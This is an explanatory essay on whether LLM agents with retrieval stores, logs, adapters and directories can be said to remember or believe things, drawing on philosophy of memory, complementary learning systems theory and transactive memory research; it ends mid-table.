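The philosopher Markus Werning argues that such a correlation needs a causal explanation. By Hans Reichenbach's principle, if two separate events are correlated, either one helped to cause the other or they have a common cause. The report can't have caused the refund because it came later. So either the refund helped to cause the report, or something else helped to cause both.

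Werning concludes that reliable remembering requires a causal link to the experience. But the agent's payments and its later reconstruction of them could have a common cause in the company's refund policy, which led the agent to pay in certain cases and now lets it work out which ones. That link doesn't pass through the agent's experience of paying. The argument therefore shows that a reliable reconstruction needs some connection to the past, but not that it needs a trace of the event.

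### Two positions in between

Werning's own theory, trace minimalism, keeps the memory trace, but in a minimal form. Álvarez explains in *Remembering and relearning* that a minimal trace comes from a single experience, contains very little information and doesn't represent the event. When the person remembers, the trace combines with general knowledge to produce a detailed scene. *From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past* presents, as a proof of principle, a computer model that rebuilds past scenes in this way.

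A log holds much more information than a minimal trace. An agent might have something closer to a minimal trace if its store kept only a short numerical code from each event, which meant nothing by itself but helped the model rebuild the event from its general knowledge.

Langland-Hassan defends the causal theory but changes what provides the link. On the older view, each trace is like a recording of one event. Many memory researchers now think several experiences shape a single trace, which then helps a person remember several events. Langland-Hassan compares such traces to props that a theater company uses in many scenes. If the same traces contribute to memories of different dinners, they can't determine which dinner someone is remembering.

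A belief can link a memory to a particular event. Langland-Hassan remembers making saag paneer, an Indian dish of spinach and cheese, because he believes he has made it only once. Cooking the dish produced that belief, which he has kept ever since. The kitchen and pans in his memory may come from other days, but the belief links the memory to the day he made the dish. He can't remember the first time he made steel-cut oats, because he has made them so often.

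He also describes a shorter-lived link, in which a man who has just locked his door finds it unusually easy to picture himself locking it. This ease helps him remember doing so, even if the picture comes from hundreds of earlier occasions. An agent has no obvious equivalent of this link once its context window is empty.

An agent's store can contain an equivalent of the belief about a single occasion. Suppose it holds a general description of how the agent handles broken goods, compiled from many cases, and a separate line saying that the agent has refunded a lamp only once. Wednesday's refund produced that line. If the agent uses both to describe the refund, it meets Langland-Hassan's conditions even though no entry describes that day in full. The line would become false if the agent refunded a second lamp.

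Verbatim logs are more like the recordings in the older picture. The log of the agent's first delivery is as exact after 200 deliveries as it was after one. Repetition can still make that log hard to find, because a similarity search may return any of the 200 logs.

### Whether relearning can count as remembering

Most of these philosophers have assumed that relearning is not remembering. Álvarez argues that several of their theories don't justify this assumption. If the simulation theory is right, a reliable system can build a memory from what other people say, so it shouldn't matter that the person had forgotten the event entirely before hearing about it. His example is an adult who seems to remember something from the age of three. The original memory may have vanished in the normal way, and the information may come from the parents' stories, which the adult no longer remembers hearing.

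The argument also applies to theories in which many experiences shape each trace, because hearing about an event could be one of those experiences. Werning allows that a vivid report can give the listener a vicarious experience of the event, which leaves its own trace. Kent could then remember the accident through the trace left by Gray's story.

Supporters of these theories could add a rule against relearning, but Álvarez thinks only intuition would support it. Relying on intuition fits poorly with their aim of following the scientific evidence. He claims only that relearning is remembering if one of these theories is true.

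Sarah Robins gives a practical reason to keep the distinction, comparing it to the difference between eyewitness testimony and hearsay. The manager could have changed $40 to $400, by mistake or on purpose, before pasting the log back into the store. The agent would then be repeating what the manager supplied, however confidently it said "I refunded". Anyone who uses an agent's account as evidence needs to know whether this happened, whatever they call remembering.

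### Four ways to know about the refund

Suppose the agent correctly tells the manager that it refunded $40 for the lamp. It might be using the verbatim log or a summary of it. The answer might instead come from a different agent whose store contains a copy of the log. Or someone might have deleted the log, so the agent has to work out what it must have done. The table assumes that the whole agent is what remembers, and that processing the complaint and the confirmation counts as observing the refund.

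| Source of the answer | Causal theory | Simulation theory | Trace minimalism | Langland-Hassan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim log | Yes, because the refund produced the log and the log produces the answer | Doubtful, because the agent copies a record instead of constructing the event | Doubtful, because there is a link but the log describes the event in full | Probably, because the log links the answer to one event |
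| Summary | Yes, for details that come from the event | Yes, if the agent reliably rebuilds the event from it | Doubtful, because even a short summary describes the event | Yes, if something from the event shows which refund it was |
| Log copied from another agent | No, because this agent didn't observe the refund | No in 2016; yes in 2022, if the agent reliably constructs the event | Possibly, if reading it is a vicarious experience that leaves a trace | No, because this agent didn't observe the refund |
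| Reconstruction after deletion | No, because no trace remains | Yes, if the method is reliable | No, unless a minimal trace remains | No, unless some other state from the event provides a link |

Retrieval from a verbatim log has the strongest claim to count as remembering on the causal theory and the weakest on the simulation theory. The log provides exactly the kind of causal link that Martin and Deutscher require, and it may match the event more closely than any human memory. But the simulation theory requires construction, and copying text into a context window constructs nothing. A simulationist could reply that the model still has to compose an answer, and that this counts as construction when it combines the log with other information. If the agent only recites the log, little of what it does counts as remembering on this theory.

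Summaries involve more construction and more risk of error. In Rugg and Renoult (2025), a memory needs a causal connection to a past event, but a person may store the memory again many times, so the connection runs through a chain of versions. A summary of a summary has a similar history. The causal theory can accept it as a memory, although strict versions allow a memory to lose content but not to gain any. If the summary says that the agent "always refunds broken goods", that claim doesn't come from what happened on Wednesday. Such errors also make it harder for the summary to count as reliable on the simulation theory.

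A copied log can mislead because it is written in the first person. If the second agent reports "I refunded the lamp", its statement is false, even though the refund took place. If the developer had instead duplicated the whole agent, with its entire store, the day after the refund, both agents would have an equal claim to the same past. Philosophers disagree about whether memories can pass from one person to another in this way.

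A reconstruction often relies on evidence that the event left behind, such as a bank statement showing a $40 payment to the customer. The refund caused the statement, but the agent's experience of making the refund did not, so the statement isn't a memory trace. An agent that infers the refund from the statement is like someone who finds a receipt in a coat pocket and realizes they must have taken a taxi. Deleting the log may also leave the entry's vector in the search index. If that vector led the model back to the right event, it would be a better candidate for a minimal trace than the log was.

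The causal theory is the most useful of these for checking what an agent did. A report from a log can have the same wording as a lucky guess, so an assessor using the theory looks for the record that distinguishes them. The simulation theory is more useful for judging how far to trust an agent whose records are incomplete.

### The handbook and other facts

These theories concern memory for events, but passage B is a refund rule and doesn't record anything that happened to the agent. Remembering it would be semantic memory, or memory for facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) points out that even a memory about one's own past can be semantic. For example, someone may remember that they visited the CN Tower as a child only because their parents told them.

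To remember a fact, a person must have learned it earlier and kept it. Note A meets this condition, but passage B doesn't, because B is in the store whether or not the agent has learned it. The agent can look up the refund rule in B, but calling this remembering uses the word loosely. If the agent read B and then wrote its own note, such as "refunds need a receipt", it would be keeping something it had learned, and that note would be as good a case of remembering as note A.

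The developer's documents can also describe events. The handbook might say that the company moved into its warehouse in May 2019. That sentence includes a place and a date, but the agent wasn't there, so it could at most remember the move as a fact.

### Whether an agent has experiences

The causal theory requires whoever remembers an event to have experienced it, and it isn't clear that an agent experiences anything. Sutton and Windhorst take Martin and Deutscher to require traces of conscious experience. If they are right, anyone who doubts that the agent is conscious should also doubt that it remembers the refund, even if its log is perfect. The simulation theory of 2022 avoids this problem because it doesn't require past experience of the event.

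Researchers who study animals have faced a similar difficulty. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving defined episodic memory as memory of what happened, where and when. He later emphasized the feeling of reliving an event, which nobody can observe in an animal. Some researchers therefore describe animals that recall these details as having "episodic-like" memory, a term that leaves open what recall feels like and would also suit AI agents.

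There is some evidence that even people can remember without feeling that the memories are their own. Michaelian and Robins describe a patient, RB, who could retrieve information from his past but lacked this feeling. Some philosophers deny that he really remembered, but others think he shows that memory doesn't require it.

On a less demanding reading, an agent observes an event if it takes in information about it as it happens and can use that information. The agent observed Wednesday's refund in this sense, because the model processed the complaint and the confirmation. But its code may also log server errors that the model never processes, and the agent doesn't observe those. A report based on one of those records is closer to reading an instrument's printout than to remembering, so an assessor should check what reached the model at the time.

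### What engineers mean by "episodic memory"

Engineers usually use "episodic memory" to mean a record of particular events, regardless of what the agent experiences. Ding and colleagues define episodic traces as the raw record of conversation turns, tool calls, their results and their times. They trace the idea to Tulving's 1972 work, and think these stores typically fail by accumulating too much rather than by forgetting. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) adds that engineers haven't settled where one episode ends and the next begins.

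They also disagree about how exact the record should be. In *MemMachine* (2026), episodic memory is the "ground truth" that an agent consults to find out what somebody said or decided. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes summaries in episodic memory, and says that engineers typically build it as an index of them. *CAST* (2026) is closer to the simulationists' view. It points out that people reconstruct a whole scene, such as an evening when a friend's dance team won first place, and it stores who did what, when and where so that an agent can do the same.

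Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents need episodic memory for long projects, such as helping to develop a large piece of software for years. They define it by five properties, none of which mentions consciousness:

- It lasts over the long term.
- The agent can reason explicitly about what it contains.
- The agent can learn from a single exposure.
- It records particular events.
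- It records their context, such as when and why they happened.

They find that ordinary retrieval from documents has the first two properties but lacks the last. They find it unclear whether it has the other two. Storing the links between entries in a graph only partly helps with context.

Wednesday's log could have all five properties if it included the time and the reason for the refund. But the copy in the other agent's store could have them too, although that agent never made a refund. A developer's statement that an agent has episodic memory is therefore weak evidence that the agent remembers its own past in Martin and Deutscher's sense. Whether it does also depends on whose actions the log records and whether the information has stayed in the agent's own store since those actions.

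## Comparing retrieval stores with changes to the model's weights

Note A and the refund log can stay in the store for years without changing the model. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, regard this as a basic weakness of agent memory, because the model starts each new request the same however many conversations the agent has had. People's brains, by contrast, physically change as their memories stabilize. A reader could easily conclude from this contrast that an agent believes or remembers only what has reached its weights. Suri and Manocha don't make that claim, but the theory of human memory they draw on is the natural place to look for support for that view.

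### A fast system and a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, tried to explain an odd pattern of amnesia. A patient known as HM lost much of his hippocampus to brain surgery. Afterward he could form almost no new memories of facts or events, and he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. His older memories seemed intact. In some other patients, the lost period goes back 15 years or more. Rats show the same pattern over days. If experimenters damaged the hippocampus within 24 hours of an experience, the rats performed at chance when tested, but later damage did much less harm. Ordinary fading can't explain this, because it would leave older memories weaker than newer ones.

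McClelland and colleagues offer an explanation called complementary learning systems theory, in which the brain learns in two ways. The hippocampus records a particular experience quickly, by making large changes to the connections between its neurons. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes only slightly with each experience and gradually picks up what many experiences have in common. A new memory therefore depends on the hippocampus at first and slowly comes to depend on the neocortex instead, a process called consolidation. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory, but it has greatly influenced the design of AI systems.

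### Why one network can't simply learn fast

Experiments with artificial neural networks suggest why the neocortex doesn't store each experience immediately. In a standard memory test, people learn a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". They gradually forget the first list, but can still recall more than half of it after mastering the second. When Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a similar task to a neural network in 1989, it lost almost all of the first list before it got a single pair from the second one right. This is called catastrophic interference. It happens because the same connections hold both lists, so changing them for one list damages the other.

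McClelland and colleagues showed the problem with more meaningful material. They trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it that penguins are birds that swim and can't fly. When they trained it repeatedly on the penguin facts alone, it learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent even plants, as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, learning took much longer but barely affected what the network already knew.

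A simple learning rule shows what is going on. Suppose a number w tracks how often birds fly, and x is 1 for a bird that flies and 0 for one that doesn't. After each bird, the network updates w:

new w = w + ε(x − w)

Here ε is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If w is 0.95 and the next bird is a penguin, a learning rate of 1 lowers w to 0, while a rate of 0.01 lowers it only to 0.94. A low rate averages over more experience, so it gives a better estimate of what birds are generally like. But even at the low rate, 100 penguins in a row lower w to 0.35. It stays near 0.95 only if the penguins are mixed in with the usual number of flying birds. A real network has many connections, so it can also learn that penguins are an exception, as long as its training continues to include other birds.

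Large language models have the same problem. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to recognize 40 kinds of relation in text, such as a person's city of birth, in eight successive tasks. Right after training on the first task, the model answered 97.5 percent of that task's questions correctly. After training on the second task, it answered none of them correctly.

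### How replay helps

In the brain, experience doesn't arrive conveniently mixed. Someone may spend a whole week with penguins. McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampus does the mixing:

1. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, in a compressed form that overlaps little with its other records.
2. During rest and sleep, it reactivates the experience, which restores something like the original pattern of activity in the neocortex.
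3. The neocortex adjusts its connections slightly each time.
4. Other experiences come up in between, either through replay or in daily life, and keep those adjustments from damaging older knowledge.
5. After many repetitions, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

Studies have found evidence of replay in rats. Hippocampal neurons that fired together while a rat explored a place fire together again while it sleeps, but about 20 times faster. Disrupting these bursts impairs memory consolidation.

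Repetition also affects which parts of a memory last, because details that recur across many occasions tend to outlast those specific to one. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who heard Neil Armstrong's words from the moon on television at a grandfather's 70th birthday party. If later reminders repeat the words but not the party, the person will remember what Armstrong said but not where they heard it.

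Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, updated the theory in 2016. They made three main changes:

- Replay can favor important experiences over common ones. A child who has met many friendly dogs and one vicious one may replay the vicious one more often, so that it isn't lost among the others.
- The neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already holds. Rats took weeks to learn where in an arena to find six flavors of food, but then learned two more locations in one attempt each. They still remembered these after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats in an unfamiliar arena did not learn new locations this quickly.
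- The hippocampus can do some generalizing of its own. Someone who has seen A with B, and B with C, can link A to C if one memory brings up the other.

### Applying the theory to agents

The store resembles the fast system. It keeps an entry after a single exposure without disturbing other entries, and part of an entry is enough to retrieve the rest. Kumaran and colleagues compare the hippocampus to the external memory of the neural Turing machine, an early network that could write to a separate memory and search it. The weights resemble the slow system because training adjusts them in small steps over a vast number of mixed examples.

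The comparison fails in several places. Most importantly, as Suri and Manocha point out, existing agent memory systems have no way to transfer what is in the store to the weights. The office agent is therefore like a person whose hippocampus works but whose neocortex stopped learning on the day they started the job. Its weights were also trained mostly on other people's writing, not on the agent's own deliveries and refunds.

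The records also differ in kind. A hippocampal record is a pattern of connections that makes sense only in the brain that formed it, whereas Note A is an English sentence that the warehouse manager or a different model could read just as well. Because the note is a file, anyone with access can copy it perfectly or delete it completely. By contrast, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Observation to Intervention* that nobody can yet delete a single association from a brain or a model's weights without affecting related knowledge.

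### Does only what reaches the weights count?

Complementary learning systems theory doesn't support the view that an agent believes or remembers only what is in its weights. In this theory, this morning's breakfast and last week's change of address depend mainly on the hippocampus, yet McClelland and colleagues treat them as memories like any other. Patients like HM remembered the preceding weeks until the damage, which is why their amnesia is a loss of memory. Kumaran and colleagues also stress that recent records have to guide action. Someone who has met a lion at a watering hole needs to avoid the place from then on, without months of consolidation or a second encounter. If people believed only what they had consolidated, they would have hardly any beliefs about the past week.

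A defender of the view could reply that hippocampal records are at least connections between neurons, so the brain's "weights" should include them, whereas note A isn't a connection of any kind. That is a fair point, but it rests on the objection that a stored sentence is the wrong kind of thing to be a belief, rather than on consolidation, and this theory doesn't help settle that dispute. The theory also doesn't show that A is a memory. A hippocampal record matters because the right cue brings it back and it then guides behavior, so the comparison supports counting A as a memory only to the extent that the agent's searches find it.

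The theory does support the claim that general, flexible use of information depends on consolidation. The hippocampus keeps similar experiences apart, which protects each record but hides what they have in common. Someone who relied on it alone could recall twenty late deliveries and never notice that they all came from the same supplier. The 2016 update softens this claim, since linking records allows some generalization. An agent can do something similar by using the results of one search to start the next. Its model also applies a lot of general knowledge to an entry, but only after a search has found that entry.

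Storing information in the weights doesn't guarantee that the agent can use it either. In one of Kim and Choi's experiments, a smaller model's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 80 to 82 points when it learned a new task without their protective method. Yet a probe fitted to the model's internal states could still distinguish the earlier categories nearly as well as before. The model had kept much of the information but could no longer answer with it. A retrieval store has the same problem when it holds a note that no search finds, so an assessor who learns that something is "in the weights" still has to test whether the agent uses it.

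### Turning conversations into weight changes

Suri and Manocha's system, CLAM, provides the missing path. A second neural network reads each session and updates a fixed-size block of numbers. It uses this block to produce an adapter, a small set of changes that the system adds to the model's weights. Ordinary training would adjust the weights in many small steps, but CLAM produces the adapter in a single pass. With one of the models, this took about ten seconds for a whole conversation history. Suri and Manocha had done the slow training in advance, teaching the second network with about 900,000 examples based on invented people. CLAM also keeps the original text in an "episodic buffer" and fetches five passages from it for each question.

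They tested three small models on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, the test based on long conversations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Memory | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | 21.9 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Text buffer only | 40.6 | 40.6 | 47.7 |
| Both | 47.7 | 51.6 | 55.3 |

The adapter works poorly in place of the text but helps when used alongside it. It helped most on the 36 percent of questions where the search missed the relevant passage, adding 12 to 15 points. When the experimenters put the right passage in the context window, the adapter still added about five points on two of the models and nothing on the third. Suri and Manocha take this as evidence that the adapter holds patterns that span several sessions and that no single passage states. However, part of the adapter is the same for every conversation, and some of the gain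 may come from that part making the model better at answering such questions.

Adapters may handle changed facts poorly. On LongMemEval questions about updated information, the text buffer alone scored 62.1 percent with each model. Adding the adapter lowered the score to 51.7 percent on Gemma and 55.2 percent on Qwen, but raised it to 69.0 percent on Mistral. There were only about 30 such questions, so the differences could be chance, but the drops would fit an adapter sometimes retaining the old value.

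Kim and Choi's method changes the model's own weights step by step, without replay or a text store. After each task, it records which patterns of input the network's connections have been handling and restricts later changes that would affect those patterns. With this protection, Llama-3.1-8B ended with an average of 77.4 percent across all eight tasks, compared with 37.6 percent without it. This shows that replay is not the only way to limit interference. However, the method teaches a network categories from many labeled examples, which is very different from teaching it one dock number from one chat.

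### Rewriting notes into general lessons

Agents can also try to consolidate without changing the weights, by having the model rewrite records of particular events as general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this often goes wrong. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory and gave it the correct solutions to turn into lessons. The model still solved every puzzle when it wrote its lessons from all of them at once, but when it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to just over half by the tenth round.

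The starting figure of 100 percent slightly overstates the model's ability, because the experimenters had picked puzzles that it happened to solve. A fairer comparison comes from ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, where average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory and 38.5 percent after ten rounds of rewriting. Newer models that managed their own notes also got worse after an initial improvement. GPT-5.5 rose from 78 percent without memory to a peak of 80, then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58, then fell to 48, which was still higher than its score without memory.

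To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same material in the same order but restricted how it could update its notes.

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted lessons, but didn't edit them | 64.0 |
| Only added lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
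| Kept the original records | 76.6 |

Rewriting caused much of the damage, but some information was already lost when the model first turned a record into a lesson. The model also combined records that didn't belong together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from catastrophic interference because the agent hadn't moved on to new tasks and its old knowledge hadn't faded; instead, its notes had come to contain errors written as confident claims.

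Milder cleanup of a retrieval store seems to be safe. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) found that removing duplicate entries lowered accuracy on LongMemEval only slightly, from 78.4 percent to 76.8 percent, while merging related entries into summaries cut it to 48.4 percent.

### Three forms of note A

The office agent could hold the information in A as the original note, as part of a general rule, or in an adapter. Suppose the agent has compiled several notes about closures into the rule "When a dock is closed, send deliveries to Dock 4."

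| Form | Use in new situations | Source | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original note | Good once the search finds it | Kept if the note names the manager and date | Edit one entry |
| General rule | Wider, but sometimes where it shouldn't apply | Lost unless the rule links to the original notes | Edit the rule and check what the agent derived from it |
| Adapter | Possible without a search, but unreliable for exact details | Lost unless training includes it, and hard to inspect | Rebuild the adapter and test for side effects |

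Unlike the note, the rule covers closures that nobody has mentioned yet. But it is wrong as soon as Dock 4 itself closes, and it could send drivers to the wrong place at a second warehouse. The manager's remark supports the note but not the rule, so an agent that follows the rule has a belief that goes beyond its evidence.

If the dock number were stored in an adapter, it could influence the agent even when nothing prompts a search, such as when the agent reads the email about the broken crane. That would bring A closer to fact D and remove one of the main reasons to doubt that the agent believes A. But a dock number is the kind of arbitrary detail that the slow system is worst at keeping, and CLAM's adapter alone answered fewer than a quarter of the LoCoMo questions. The agent might also know the dock number but be unable to tell a driver who said that deliveries had moved. Training A into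 the model's shared weights would be worse, because other companies that use the model might get advice about Dock 4.

If deliveries later move to Dock 6, correcting the note takes one edit. Correcting the adapter requires rebuilding it from the updated records, which is quick with a system like CLAM as long as the developer has kept those records. An agent that corrects only the note will have "Dock 6" in its store and traces of "Dock 4" in its adapter. It may then give the right answer when the search succeeds and the old one when it fails.

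## Deciding what it is worth to know where information is stored

When note A is in neither the agent's weights nor its context window, the context window may still contain the line "delivery docks: see the deliveries file". An agent with this pointer is better off than one with nothing. Psychologists have studied how people rely on similar pointers.

### How couples share the work of remembering

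During a blackout, someone who doesn't know where the candles are can find them by asking a partner who does. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) uses this example to explain transactive memory, an idea the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced in the 1980s. Each partner remembers some things in detail and keeps a rough directory of what the other knows, so together they can use far more information than either remembers.

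In 1995, Wegner named three processes that a group needs to store information across its members and find it again. Directory updating means learning who knows what. Information allocation means passing new items to the right member, and retrieval coordination means using the directory to plan how to find an item. In a small company, people learn that the warehouse manager deals with docks, forward news about docks to the manager, and ask the manager when a driver calls about one.

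A directory starts with guesses based on things like a person's age or job. It improves when people agree on who will handle what, find out about each other's interests, or notice who heard some news first or most recently.

Wegner and colleagues tested the theory on 59 dating couples. They kept some couples together and paired the members of the others with strangers. Each pair studied 64 facts in seven categories, such as food and history, without talking. In half the pairs, they assigned each category to one partner. They then tested everyone alone and counted the facts that at least one partner recalled.

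| Pair | No assigned categories | Assigned categories |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

Without instructions, couples did somewhat better than strangers, although Wegner and colleagues call this "not particularly robust". Couples agreed on which partner was the expert in 5.5 of the seven categories, compared with 4.0 for strangers. When the researchers assigned categories, couples did much worse than strangers, probably because the assignments clashed with the division of labor they already had. The same could happen to an agent if a developer reorganized its files but left it with an index based on the old arrangement.

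### Knowing that, knowing where and knowing who

Someone who knows that deliveries go to Dock 4 can direct a driver at once. Someone who knows only that the dock number is in the deliveries file has to open the file first, and someone who knows only that the warehouse manager has the number has to reach the manager and get an answer.

Neither kind of pointer rules out any dock. If the company has four docks and the agent must answer without looking or asking, a pointer alone gives it at most a one in four chance of being right.

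Two pointers can also refer to each other, so that neither leads to the information. Suppose the manager stops remembering dock numbers because the agent keeps track of them, while the agent's index reads "docks: ask the manager". Each lists the other as the source, and neither has the numbers. Wegner and colleagues describe a similar lapse in couples, where each partner fails to remember something because they expect the other to remember it.

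### "It only believes that its notes say where"

A skeptic can use this distinction to argue that the office agent doesn't believe that deliveries go to Dock 4, only that the location is in its notes. Clark and Chalmers rejected a similar description of Otto as "one step too many". Their reply is weaker when the agent's context window contains a pointer to the notes but not the dock number, because the skeptic's description then matches what is in the context window.

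The two descriptions lead to different expectations when something goes wrong:

| Situation | The agent believes deliveries go to Dock 4 | The agent believes only that its notes say where |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has deleted the note | It has lost the belief and may not notice | It looks for the note and reports that it is missing |
| Someone has changed the note to "Dock 5" | It now has a false belief about docks and sends drivers to Dock 5 | It has the same belief as before, reads the note and sends drivers to Dock 5 |
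| The store takes a minute to respond | It hesitates, like someone trying to recall a name | It tells the driver that it has to check |
| A heavy machine is due, and an email says the crane at Dock 4 is broken | It sees a problem | It sees no problem unless something prompts it to check |

Not all of these differences are useful as tests. An agent that reports a missing note evidently had a belief about its notes, but it may also have had one about docks. People who say "I knew her name a minute ago" knew the name and also knew that they knew it. Changing the note sends drivers to Dock 5 on either description, so their destination doesn't show which description is correct. A delay is weak evidence too, since people also need time to remember things.

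The broken crane is the best test. The email doesn't ask where deliveries go, so an agent that knows only where to find the answer has no question to look up. An agent that regularly notices such problems is using the dock number in its reasoning, which the rival description leaves out. A good pointer can reduce this difference, because a model that sees the line about delivery docks may connect it with the crane and open the file. So an assessor should run the test with and without the pointer.

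For the rival description to be true, something in the agent must also serve as its belief about its notes. An index file in the context window could do so. But in some agents, the code searches the store before every answer and pastes in the results, and nothing in the agent represents the fact that its notes cover docks. For those agents, the skeptic would replace a belief that has a written record with one that has none.

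### Directories in agents

The simplest directory is an index file, such as the one Claude Code loads at the start of each session. Tool descriptions serve a similar purpose. If the office agent has a tool described as "searches the staff handbook", the model can infer that refund rules are probably in the handbook, much as people guess what a stranger knows from the stranger's job.

Agents that work in teams may also have a directory of each other's specialities. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes LLMA-Mem, a memory system that keeps a profile of each agent's abilities and a record of which teams did well on which tasks. It uses both to divide up jobs and assign roles. In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), a language model acting as manager rewrites the directory after every round of work, noting, for example, that one agent found three inconsistencies in the data.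 The other agents read this summary instead of the whole discussion.

According to *Hivemind* (2026), company directories of who knows what tend to go out of date until people stop using them. *Hivemind* proposes instead that each employee's AI agent answer questions from other employees' agents, with no central store.

Either a directory or the store it describes can fail while the other is in order. Suppose the office agent finds its notes only through an index. Note A might be in the deliveries file while the index reads "delivery docks: see the maintenance file". Or the index might correctly name the deliveries file, but someone has deleted the note from it.

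| | Entry intact, directory wrong | Directory right, entry gone |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent finds | A file with nothing about deliveries | The right file, without the note |
| Does it know that deliveries go to Dock 4? | Not in any way it can use | No |
| Does it know where to find the number? | No, it has a false belief about this | No, but it knows where the number used to be |
| Does it know who has the number? | Only if the index also names the manager | Only if the index also names the manager |
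| Remedy | Correct the index or search every file | Ask the manager again |

In the first case, an inspector who opened the store would find the right answer and might conclude that the agent knew it. But the agent would not reach that answer whatever a driver asked, so the note does not function as a belief. If the agent also had an ordinary similarity search, it could still find the note for some questions, and for those there would be as much reason as before to say that it believes the answer.

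In the second case, the number isn't in the deliveries file, so the agent can't know that it is. The pointer still has some value, because the agent can infer from it that there was once an answer and that something has gone wrong. An agent without the pointer might assume that nobody had ever told it about docks.

A backup search can find entries whose pointers are wrong, but not entries that have been lost. Suppose an agent should have 1,000 entries, but 50 are gone. Of the remaining 950, 95 have wrong pointers, and a search of the whole store finds 76 of those. The agent can then reach 931 entries, the 855 with correct pointers plus the 76 found by searching. A perfect search would raise the total only to 950, because the other 50 are no longer in the store.

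### What people remember about information they have saved

In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on how people remember information that a computer can supply. According to *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, people who expected to have later access to information remembered less of it but better remembered where to find it. If so, people treat a computer somewhat like a partner with a good memory.

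The first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Participants answered difficult trivia questions and then named the colors in which words appeared. People are slower to name the color of a word that is already on their minds, and the participants were slower with computer words than with other words. The effect size was a correlation of 0.37 in a sample of 69 people.

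Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated this experiment as one of 21 replications. The correlation was 0.11 with 104 participants and 0.05 after they raised the number to 234. The 0.05 correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.45). The replication had about an 81 percent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

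The original researchers didn't respond to requests for their materials, and the two versions of the experiment differed. In the original, for example, participants had to remember a new six-digit number for each word, while in the replication they kept the same number throughout. Camerer and colleagues think this is an implausible explanation for the result but can't rule it out.

This failure counts against the claim that hard questions make people think of computers. It doesn't count directly against the findings about remembering where information is, because Camerer and colleagues repeated only the first experiment. The British Psychological Society pointed out another limit of those findings. The participants typed trivia into a computer and never used the internet, so they might have done the same with a notebook or a friend.

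Other experiments support the more general claim that people remember less of what they store elsewhere. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people copied patterns. Those who relied more on looking back at the original worked faster but remembered less of it afterward, at least when they didn't expect a memory test. *Digital amnesia* reports that people who took screenshots of artworks remembered them much less well than people who only looked at them.

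These people learned less because they relied on the record, but the office agent's weights would have stored nothing about Dock 4 even if the agent had never written note A.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

Having access to information can also make people overestimate what they know. *Too humble for words* describes evidence that when the internet is available, people give higher ratings to their ability to answer factual questions without it. They also think they can explain a natural phenomenon better after hearing that experts understand it. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* cites six studies in which looking things up gave people the illusion that they had the knowledge themselves, and one that did not find this effect.

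These results are a reason for caution about everyday remarks such as "the assistant knows your address". If people mistake their own access to information for knowledge, they may make the same mistake about agents, which would make such remarks weak evidence of what an agent believes. An agent might make a similar mistake about itself. If the office agent says it knows the refund policy because it has a handbook tool, an assessor should check whether the tool returns the passage on refunds.

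The confusion can be harmless. The same review notes that a doctor who overrates their own knowledge while using a reference source may still predict their performance correctly if they will have that source at work. Similarly, an agent's claim to know the refund policy is a good guide to what it will do, as long as it can and does consult the handbook.

### A repository shared by independent agents

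*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) applies Wegner's idea to a large group of agents that don't otherwise work together. "Producer" agents save records of tasks they have completed, and "consumer" agents search those records for help, though the same agent can do both.

The system divides each record into overlapping pieces. It indexes each piece by the producer's task and situation, and stores the next five steps, beginning with what the producer did. A consumer in a similar situation can then see how another agent continued. A language model decides at each step whether to search. Kim and colleagues also trained rerankers, programs that choose one piece from the top 20 results. They judged a piece by whether it improved the consumer's result over having no help, not by how similar it looked.

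They tested 34 consumer models on simulated household tasks in ALFWorld and website tasks in WebArena. The table shows average results without the repository, with similarity search, and with SVMRank, the best reranker for ALFWorld.

| Set-up | ALFWorld: success (%) | ALFWorld: steps | WebArena: success (%) | WebArena: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repository | 47.1 | 11.8 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Similarity search | 55.1 | 11.2 | 20.5 | 20.3 |
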